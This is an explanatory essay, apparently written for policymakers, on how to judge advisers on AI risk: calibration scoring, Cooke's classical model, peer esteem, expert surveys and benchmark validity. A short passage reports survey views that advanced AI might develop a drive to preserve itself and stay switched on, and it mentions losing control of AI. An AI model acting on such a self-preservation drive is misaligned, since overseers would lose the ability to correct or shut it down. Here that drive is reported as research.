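Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + 0.21

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall rate of 70%. The last term, 0.7 × 0.3, depends only on the events. The first adviser has a calibration error of 0.04 and no discrimination, the second has zero for both, and the third has a calibration error of 0.019 and discrimination of 0.21.

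A Brier score on its own can hide poor calibration. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of an expert who puts the chance of heads at 50% on each of 100 coin tosses. He gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although in the second case he is badly wrong about the coin. A policymaker who receives an adviser's score should also ask how often the adviser's forecasts came true at each stated probability, such as 50% or 70%.

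An adviser can sound mild and still make a very confident claim by giving a low probability. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study gave a median forecast of about 0.1% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, so they were claiming much more certainty than someone who says 10%.

### How listeners respond to confidence

In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Wake Forest University's earlier announcement of the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the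 overconfident adviser, even though both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that confidence can make a witness more credible, but less credible once listeners learn that the witness has made a mistake. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read versions of a court transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt. The students found the sure witness more credible, unless the transcript showed that the witness had got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, in which case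 they found the doubtful witness more credible. In the second, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they favoured the other.

In a later pair of experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well the two match. This is a sensible way to judge a witness whose errors come out in court, but it is less helpful when nobody can point to an error.

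Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much it matters whether people see an adviser's errors. They showed 184 people, mostly students, head-and-shoulders photographs of strangers and offered prizes for guessing each stranger's weight accurately. Participants then received advice from a fictional adviser and could revise their guesses. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and hesitant ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants saw the true weight after each one.

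Under these conditions, confidence did not help inaccurate advisers. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of accurate advisers at 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if hesitant. They rated inaccurate advisers at 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if hesitant. When revising their guesses, participants relied on accuracy and largely ignored confidence.

In the second study, which had 377 participants, some got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some had to pay for it, and some got none. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion by how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice, as a percentage of the distance between the two. Participants who got no feedback moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers and 60% of the way towards hesitant ones. The advisers' accuracy made no difference to these participants because they could not detect it.

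The participants who had to pay to check advice are perhaps the closest to a busy legislator. A check cost one lottery ticket, a perfect answer earned two, and only 44% of these participants ever bought a check. Confident advisers also discouraged checking: 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought at least one check, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant adviser. Participants who never paid moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's advice and 42% of the way towards a hesitant adviser's. Confidence made no difference among those who did pay, but they may have been more careful to begin with, since they chose to buy checks.

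The conditions the students faced resemble those for different kinds of questions about AI risk. A minister can usually pay to have a claim about today's models checked but gets no feedback on a claim about catastrophe in 2050, and the students relied on confidence most when they got no feedback. The comparison is limited, because guessing weights for a lottery ticket is very different from drafting a law, and real advisers are seldom right or wrong every time. Where checking is possible, the results also suggest checking the most confident adviser's claims first, because staff are otherwise likely to check that adviser least.

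Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless certainty seemed reasonable in the situation. Both groups may be relying on appearances. Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, even if it is lower on average. This is partly reasonable, because an adviser who can tell likely events from unlikely ones will give them different probabilities. But an adviser who lacks this ability can also vary her probabilities, and may do so on purpose if she knows about the effect.

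*The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* reports that people can learn how accurate and well calibrated an adviser is, even without feedback, by noticing how often the advice agrees with their own confident opinions. This worked in a visual judgement task when participants formed their opinions independently of the adviser. Novices on AI have few confident opinions of their own about it. If they took their opinions from newspapers, they would mostly learn which advisers agree with the newspapers.

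An adviser's confidence is an inconsistent guide to accuracy. Sah and colleagues note that earlier researchers often found the two related, but sometimes only weakly or not at all. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that experts predict more accurately than novices but also claim more precision, so the two groups are often about equally overconfident. Plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback can reduce overconfidence, but few jobs provide it. Police officers, for example, grow more confident with experience in their ability to detect lies.

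### Cooke's test questions

If listeners can't judge calibration from an adviser's manner, they can test it. The best-known procedure is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988. Analysts have since used it for volcanoes, food-borne disease, nuclear safety and much else. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the steps:

1. Analysts write the questions they need answered, for which there are no adequate data, and a set of test questions from the same field, often about ten. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts do or soon will.
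2. Each expert answers every question with three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
3. Analysts compare her ranges with the true answers to the test questions, which gives a score for calibration.
4. They give her a second score for informativeness, which is higher when her ranges are narrower.
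5. They multiply the two scores to get her weight. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight at all.
6. They combine the experts' answers using these weights, and check on the test questions whether the combination does better than a plain average.

The calibration score in the third step is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Over ten questions, about one true answer should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges. The chance that three or more fall outside is 7%, four or more 1%, and five or more 0.2%. The full score also depends on how the answers fall on either side of the middle number. Calibration scores differ between experts by factors of thousands or more, while informativeness differs by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

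Most experts score badly on calibration. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, a common threshold for statistical tests. About a third scored below 0.0001. In a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 test questions, and their scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An equally weighted combination of their answers scored 0.04, while a combination weighted by performance, which used only two of the nine specialists, scored 0.93.

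That last comparison is biased in the method's favor, because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test the result. A fairer check is to set the weights with some of the test questions and score the combination on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this, setting the weights with every possible selection of 80% of the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, as measured by the product of calibration and informativeness. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the check to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

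However, the gain came from narrower ranges. On questions that had not been used to set the weights, equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. The count of 42 out of 49 is therefore weaker support for performance weights if a policymaker mainly wants to avoid false certainty.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40. Cooke, who invented the method and co-wrote the favourable studies, replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against it. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it lands heads as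 often as tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If an analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%. Cooke's objection is sound, but it doesn't show how large the true advantage is.

Cooke and his colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which should make little difference if no expert is better than another. Experts differed far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, and the odds against a gap that large arising by chance were at least a million to one. So some experts are persistently better calibrated than others, at least over one set of questions in their own field.

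### Test questions for AI advisers

A legislative office could use the same idea before a hearing, but the choice of questions matters a lot. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public policy, gave people a true-or-false quiz on facts such as who won the 2017 Nobel prize in economics. Participants were 72% confident on average but right 60% of the time. A quiz like this can teach people about overconfidence, but Colson and Cooke warn against using general knowledge questions to choose experts, because performance on them doesn't predict performance in the expert's own field.

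Good questions are specific and have answers that nobody can look up. Cooke and his colleagues give one from a study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. It asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. For AI, an office could draw on unpublished surveys, forthcoming statistics and tests by a government laboratory:

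- Of 200 disguised requests for help with a cyberattack, how many did a named model refuse?
- What share of this country's hospitals told the health ministry's latest survey that they use AI to read scans?
- How many AI incidents did companies report to the regulator last quarter, and in how many was a person injured?
- How much electricity will next month's official figures show that data centres used last year?
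- How many of the companies that had to file a safety report this year filed it on time?

The adviser gives a low, middle and high number for each question, and the office seals the answers until the true values are known. With ten questions, an official can count by hand how many true values fall outside the ranges. One or two is fine, and four or more is a bad sign. The official should also compare the widths of different advisers' ranges, since anyone can pass by making theirs very wide. The full method takes more work, and Hanea and Nane call it fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

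Testing calibration with questions about AI is especially risky because one cause can drive many of the answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) explains that if such a cause surprises the experts, it pushes the true values to the same side of everyone's ranges. Ten questions about test scores would largely measure whether an adviser had guessed the pace of progress, which nearly everyone has recently underestimated. The list above therefore mixes technical questions with ones about hospitals, electricity and the behaviour of companies, but it still covers only the present and the next few months. An adviser who does well on it has shown that she knows the limits of her knowledge about AI today, which is useful when she testifies on that subject.

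### What a listener can infer from "10%"

Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts, and human extinction can happen at most once. Suppose an adviser gave each of a series of unrelated dangers a 10% chance, and none of them happened. If she were well calibrated, the chance of that result would fall below 5% only once the series reached 29 dangers. If she had given each a 1% chance, it would take 299.

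The classical model can't fill the gap. Colson and Cooke describe its ideal target as something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new chemical is to humans, which experts can reason about from tests on other animals. They add that where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, there may be no predictive expertise to find. An AI catastrophe would depend on how companies, governments and future AI systems behave. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there are few methods for putting probabilities on scenarios of AI catastrophe.

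An adviser who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still tells her listeners that she thinks survival is nine times as likely but does not consider the danger remote. If she has made many 10% forecasts on other subjects and about a tenth came true, they know she means the number literally and not as "I can't rule it out". Hubinger's phrase, "more than 10%", is less informative because it sets no upper limit.

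A novice can also check whether an adviser's numbers fit together. Her estimate of the chance of human extinction within 20 years can't be lower than her estimate for ten. If she believes that only very powerful AI could kill everyone, and gives it a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, she can't consistently put the chance of extinction by AI in that time at 10%. Failing such checks shows that she hasn't thought the number through, though she can pass them and still be wrong.

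It also helps to ask which estimates went into the number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a risk into steps and has experts estimate each with a range. For cyberattacks, the experts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage is to succeed and how much damage follows. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold, anyone can compare that with the next year's losses, but nobody can do the same with a prediction that damage will increase "significantly". They intend the method to cover loss of control over AI too, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check it against.

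An adviser who puts the risk at 10% might mean an 80% chance that powerful AI arrives, a 50% chance that it then has dangerous goals, and a 25% chance that people then fail to stop it. A policymaker can ask a sceptic which of these figures she rejects. Each figure has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, because multiplying the figures as if the steps were unrelated can make the total far too low or too high.

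Suppose a minister has questioned both advisers and still can't tell which to believe. If one says 10% and the other 0.1%, and she gives each a 50% chance of having the right number, her own estimate should be about 5%. That is half the worried adviser's figure but about 50 times the sceptic's. To bring it below 1%, she would have to be about 91% sure that the sceptic is right. The same arithmetic would give influence to anyone who named a large enough number, so she needs other evidence that a new adviser is reliable before giving them equal weight.

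## Credentials and the esteem of peers

Officials who need to check an adviser quickly usually look at her credentials and ask other experts about her. They may learn about her qualifications, her productivity and the esteem of her peers, which are different things. A qualification, such as a doctorate, shows that she completed a course of training. Productivity is how much she publishes and how often other people cite it. Peer esteem is how highly others in her field rate her, which they show through prizes, appointments, invitations and conversation. One often leads to another, since a researcher usually needs a doctorate to get a research job, and the papers she writes there can win prizes. But many people with doctorates publish little, and a high citation count can come from fashion or even fraud.

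Peer esteem looks like the most useful of these to a novice. Other scientists can judge whether an experiment was well designed, which a minister can't. They also review one another's drafts, try to repeat one another's results and often know who did the real work on a joint paper. If colleagues can see competence directly, a novice can rely on their judgement. Goldman included appraisals by such "meta-experts" among his five sources of evidence for this kind of reason.

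This works only if the colleagues have seen the relevant work. Ideally they would have watched the adviser answer questions like the minister's and learned how her answers turned out. Academics mostly see research, which is a different job. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce notes that some definitions of an expert require the ability to help laypeople with problems they couldn't solve alone, while others require the ability to advance a field. He prefers to define experts by their contribution to research, which is also what universities and prize committees mostly reward. But a minister mainly needs help with a problem. In one of Croce's examples, a young woman in a closed community led by a faith healer reads an introductory medical textbook. She could do her neighbours a lot of good, but no medical researcher would consider her a peer.

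### Six workshops on frogs, weeds and disease

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether scientists can tell which of their colleagues will give accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with 123 people who worked on subjects such as animal and plant diseases, public health, frogs and weeds. The participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

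Participants introduced themselves and described their training, experience and current role. They then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on test questions about the workshop's subject. The organisers took the five to ten questions from unpublished results, regulators' databases and similar sources. Each participant gave a best guess and a range for every question, saw the other answers, discussed them in most cases, and then answered again in private.

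The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Across all the workshops, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their average rating from others was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In two workshops, most of the participants were strangers with only a one-minute introduction to judge by, and the correlations were still 0.68 and 0.85. Seniority seems to have counted most. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in all six workshops, while publications and qualifications were each significantly related to ratings in only two.

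The ratings were much less closely related to accuracy. The table shows the correlation between participants' peer ratings and the size of their errors. A negative number means highly rated people tended to make smaller errors, so it counts in favour of peer esteem.

| Workshop | People | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Melbourne | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
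| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that only testing, not peer status, can identify the accurate people in a group. The workshops were too small to fully support that conclusion. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a workshop of that size would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

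Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, which suggests a real but modest relationship. The average of the second-round correlations, weighted towards the larger workshops, is −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.01). If the true correlation is −0.18, the higher-rated of two participants would be more accurate about 56% of the time. At −0.36, the most favourable end of the interval, this would rise to about 62%. Peer esteem therefore probably predicted accuracy slightly better than chance in these workshops, but is unlikely to have done much better.

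The strangers in the workshops reached similar opinions after hearing the same one-minute introductions. When an official asks three scientists to name the best person on a subject and they all give the same name, their agreement may likewise come from a CV they have all seen or a famous colleague they have all heard of. In that case, the three answers may give the official little more evidence than one would.

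In most of the workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was at least as accurate as its most highly rated member's answer. This comparison favours the group because the member's answers were from before the discussion. In one workshop, the most highly rated person was the second most accurate and slightly outperformed the group's average.

### Forecasts by 208 academics

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) reports a larger test, which included citations. The two economists had nearly 10,000 people do a simple online task under 18 conditions. Some conditions varied the pay, and others used psychological motivators such as comparisons with other workers. The economists told academics how hard people had worked under three of the conditions and asked them to forecast effort under the other 15. Of the 314 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists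 they contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

Highly cited academics were no more accurate than the rest, and if anything slightly less accurate. Full professors did no better than assistant professors. Academics who had published on the idea behind a condition were no better at forecasting its results. Familiarity with the online platform didn't help. PhD students did at least as well as the academics.

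DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics which forecasters would be most accurate. The academics predicted that highly cited academics would do significantly better and PhD students worse. They were wrong, even though they were judging people in their own field on a task close to their daily work. A policymaker who asks professors whom to consult may well get the names of highly cited academics.

Asking several people helped far more than choosing a distinguished one. The average academic's forecasts were off by 8% of the typical score, while the average of all 208 forecasts was off by 5% and beat 96% of the individual academics. Averaging the forecasts of only five academics also improved accuracy greatly.

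Forecasters who were more accurate about one simple payment condition tended to be more accurate about the others. Among students and online workers, each 100 points of extra accuracy on this trial condition went with about 30 points of extra accuracy on the others. Among academics, the figure was only 9, so one question is a poor way to choose between professors. The method worked much better for finding talented students. The economists used the trial question, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out the top 20% of undergraduates and PhD students, who then outperformed the academics by 15%.

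### Forecasting and understanding

A professor might fairly object that these tests don't measure what she is good at. She may be able to explain why an incentive works, spot a flaw in a study or tell a minister that his question rests on a mistake, and still predict scores no better than a student. Neither experiment rules out that eminent scientists understand their subjects better than junior ones.

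But policymakers ask for forecasts more often than they may realise. DellaVigna and Pope give the example of an economist who advises a policymaker to reword a letter so that more people will join a programme. The economist is predicting that the new letter will work better than the old one. An adviser who recommends that companies run safety tests on AI models before releasing them is predicting that the tests will catch dangerous ones. A deep understanding of the subject should improve such predictions, and policymakers need to know if it doesn't.

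Training did help forecasters get closer to the actual results. By that measure, undergraduates did somewhat worse than academics, business students did clearly worse and online workers did much worse. But the groups were about equally good at putting the conditions in the right order. The online workers' average forecast even ranked the conditions slightly better than the academics' did, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.83. The laypeople had mostly misjudged how hard people would work overall. A minister would therefore have gained more from academics' training when asking how much a policy will achieve than when asking which of several policies will achieve most.

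DellaVigna and Pope explain their results with a simple model in which each person's forecast is the truth plus random error. The academics' errors are smaller than the laypeople's and more similar in size. In that case, knowing that a forecaster is an academic helps predict their accuracy, but academics differ too little from one another for citations to help much in predicting who is more accurate. Similarly, Burgman and colleagues cite earlier findings that experts usually estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do, and that experience improves judgement in physics and weather forecasting, where people soon learn whether they were right.

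### Who counts as a peer on AI risk

Economists broadly agree on who is an economist, but there is no such agreement on who is an expert on AI risk. The candidates include machine-learning researchers, who build AI systems; safety researchers, who study how to keep those systems under control; forecasters; and social scientists who study how technology affects people. Each group knows more than the others about something relevant.

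Surveys of expert opinion on AI differ widely in whom they include. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) invited a wider range of authors, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and analysed 4,260 responses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted people as experts if they had worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantive works. Only nine of its 272 experts reported working for a company that builds the most advanced models.

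The results can seem contradictory. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the summer 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

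Most of this difference probably comes from the questions. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about criminals using AI next year. O'Donovan's team also counted worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, at 4%. The 3% is evidence about priorities, so a politician would be misusing it by quoting it to show that 97% of AI researchers dismiss the danger. We also don't know how well the respondents represent the field. Fewer than 8% of the people invited started the survey, and the analysis covers about 4% of those invited.

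Commentators also disagree about whether AI researchers are the right people to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in science and technology studies, object to treating them as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise suggests that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the survey at the research group AI Impacts, replies in the group's *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how sound the survey's methods are. O'Donovan's team also recommend that policymakers concentrate on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones, a judgement about priorities that a survey of researchers can't settle.

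Opinions may also have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

The choice of peers matters less for some questions than for others. In May and June 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median AI expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The AI experts and superforecasters had quite different credentials, but a policymaker would have heard much the same from either group.

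### What AI researchers expected of mathematics

Machine-learning researchers should have their greatest advantage on questions about how quickly AI will improve, but their forecasts for mathematics were far too slow. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a December 2024 survey of researchers who had all published at top AI venues. Their median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

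Better formal credentials on this question would be hard to find. But the respondents mostly earned theirs by making systems work, often on a narrow problem, and few get regular practice at predicting the whole field. The forecast also required some idea of what makes a mathematical problem hard, which isn't part of most AI researchers' training. Still, one badly wrong median forecast doesn't make their knowledge useless. AI experts have underestimated recent progress less than superforecasters or the public have.

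The median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. Karger and colleagues found that differences between experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel account for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Two legislators who each consult one well-qualified expert may therefore get very different pictures.

### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

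Some of the widest disagreements are between the most eminent people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists well-known experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun and Hinton both won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, so the prize gives a novice no reason to prefer one to the other. Less famous specialists are divided too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about how dangerous it would be for AI to improve itself, when that might happen and whether it is possible.

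*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. When respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

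Many respondents didn't know the main ideas of safety research. For example, only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew such ideas were also more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

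Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, a policymaker should discount the opinion of a machine-learning researcher who has never studied the arguments, much as she would discount a programmer's opinion on computer security. The data support this explanation only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that people exaggerate the risks was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

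The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Philosophers of religion know the arguments for God's existence better than other philosophers do and are more likely to believe in God, but many chose the subject because they already believed. Knowing the literature on AI catastrophe also doesn't show that the literature is right, since people can master a false theory, as Franz Gall did with phrenology.

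Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Respondents' opinions hardly changed. If scepticism came mainly from ignorance of the arguments, one might expect the warnings to have had more effect. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and people learn little about a field from a short extract.

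Safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with the technical side of machine learning, especially its harder concepts. A policymaker could fairly ask machine-learning researchers what they have read about loss of control, and ask safety researchers what they know about how current systems work.

### Using credentials as a minimum

Credentials are most useful for screening out people who lack basic competence, and much less useful for ranking those who remain. This is partly because those who remain differ much less in training but still differ in everything else that affects accuracy. Suppose the correlation between training and accuracy is 0.5 in the whole population. The better trained of two people chosen at random would then be the more accurate about two times in three. If an official considers only the best-trained tenth, the correlation among them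 falls to about 0.23, and the better trained of two would be the more accurate less than 60% of the time.

So it makes sense to set a minimum level of credentials and ignore differences above it. An office that wants advice on whether a model can help hackers could require experience testing such models, but ignore the difference between 50 publications and 200. It could then ask everyone who meets the minimum a set of test questions, since one question separates experts poorly. Tests may be easier to arrange than officials fear. Of the 124 people who took part in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, only one refused to let the researchers use their answers.

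The minimum qualification has to suit the question. If a committee required publications in machine learning for every hearing on AI, it would exclude David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who isn't a programmer, even from a hearing on how the company handles safety. Nobody has shown that people with any particular qualification make better estimates of the chance of catastrophe over several decades. For that question, a committee could still require witnesses to know either how current AI systems work or the main arguments about losing control of them. It could then invite people from both groups to explain to each other where the other group goes wrong.

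## Argument quality: what a non-expert can check

When advisers explain where their opponents go wrong, a policymaker can judge them by their arguments as well as by their records and reputations. But she can't tell whether most of the technical claims in those arguments are true, so she has to work out what else she can learn from them.

### Following an argument and judging the arguer

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can give a novice reason to believe its conclusion. In direct justification, the novice has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Suppose an adviser says that a bill won't apply to an AI company because it covers only firms with yearly revenue above $500 million, and the company's revenue is $200 million. A legislator can read the bill and the company's accounts and reach the conclusion herself.

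Technical arguments often rest on premises that a novice can't check, and even when she can confirm a premise, she may not know how much it proves. If an adviser says that a model behaved well in 1,000 safety tests, the novice can check the count, but she doesn't know whether the model would behave differently outside a test.

In indirect justification, the novice draws a conclusion about the arguer. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert answers every piece of evidence her rival offers, while the rival never answers hers. The novice can't tell whether the answers are good, but greater expertise may best explain the performance, and the person with greater expertise is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this kind of performance "dialectical superiority" and treats it as evidence, though not proof. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign.

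One objection is that people can learn to perform well without knowing much. Goldman himself warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that a witness's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for a convincing manner, as in adversarial courts.

Goldman judges dialectical superiority by whether an expert has a reply to each objection, not by how polished the replies are. This test isn't fully reliable, because a novice can't tell a real rebuttal from one that only sounds like a rebuttal. It may even favour the worse adviser, since careful experts sometimes concede a point or admit that they don't know.

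A rival expert can help a legislator judge an expert's argument. She knows where the weak points are, so she is harder to bluff than the legislator. The legislator can ask her whether an answer met her objection and, if not, what is missing. After a few rounds, the dispute may narrow to something anyone can check, such as whether a company ran a particular test.

Some sceptics, as Ribeiro describes them in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, think non-experts lack the basic capacity to judge the merits of conflicting expert testimony. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) object in *Non experts* that Goldman assumes a competent and unbiased novice. They draw on a review by the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who found that strong arguments can persuade people to accept unwelcome conclusions, but that people more readily accept messages that fit what they already believe. A legislator who finds one adviser's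 reasoning stronger should therefore ask herself whether she already liked the conclusion.

### Four checks

A novice can check some parts of an argument without technical training. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo describe a 2011 study in which Elizabeth Anderson argued that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills could work out whom to believe about climate change. They could find, for example, that people who denied human influence on the climate avoided peer review and kept repeating claims without answering the published refutations. A policymaker can ask similar questions about advisers on AI:

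- Does the cited source support the claim? Anyone who opens the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, can see that it doesn't show that 97% of AI researchers dismiss existential risk.
- Do important words keep their meaning? An adviser could call an event that kills 50 people a "catastrophe", and a few sentences later use the word to mean human extinction. A listener can catch the switch by asking for a definition and substituting it wherever the word appears.
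- Can the adviser state her opponent's best case in a way that the opponent accepts? A committee can find out by asking the opponent.
- What would change the adviser's mind? In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study on AI risk, people on both sides could name something.

No one has measured how much more often reliable advisers pass these checks than unreliable ones do. The checks are probably better evidence of honesty and care than of competence, since an adviser can pass all four and still be wrong. Some are also easier to prepare for than others, because an adviser can rehearse a fair summary of the opposing case or a list of things that would change her mind, but she can't change what a published source contains. Her answer about what would change her mind is harder to interpret when the subject is decades away, because an honest adviser may say that nothing likely to happen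 soon would change it much. People who understand the opposing case may also still disagree with it, as in a forecasting tournament where four months of debate changed few forecasts of existential risk.

### From a test score to a claim about danger

Many arguments about AI start from a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

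Suppose an adviser says, "This model beats people with PhDs on graduate-level science questions, so it could help an amateur make a biological weapon." The claim is about what an untrained person could achieve with the model's help. The test might be GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only about 65% of them correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity to compare a claim with a test. The table applies them to the weapons claim.

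| Validity | Question | The weapons claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant? | No. It includes no laboratory work. |
| Criterion | Do scores match an accepted standard? | Unknown. Someone would have to compare them with trials in which amateurs attempt harmless laboratory tasks. |
| Construct | Does it measure the right ability? | Only partly. Choosing an answer from a list is different from guiding a beginner whose experiment is failing. |
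| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Unknown. The public version may refuse to help, and an amateur may not know what to ask. |
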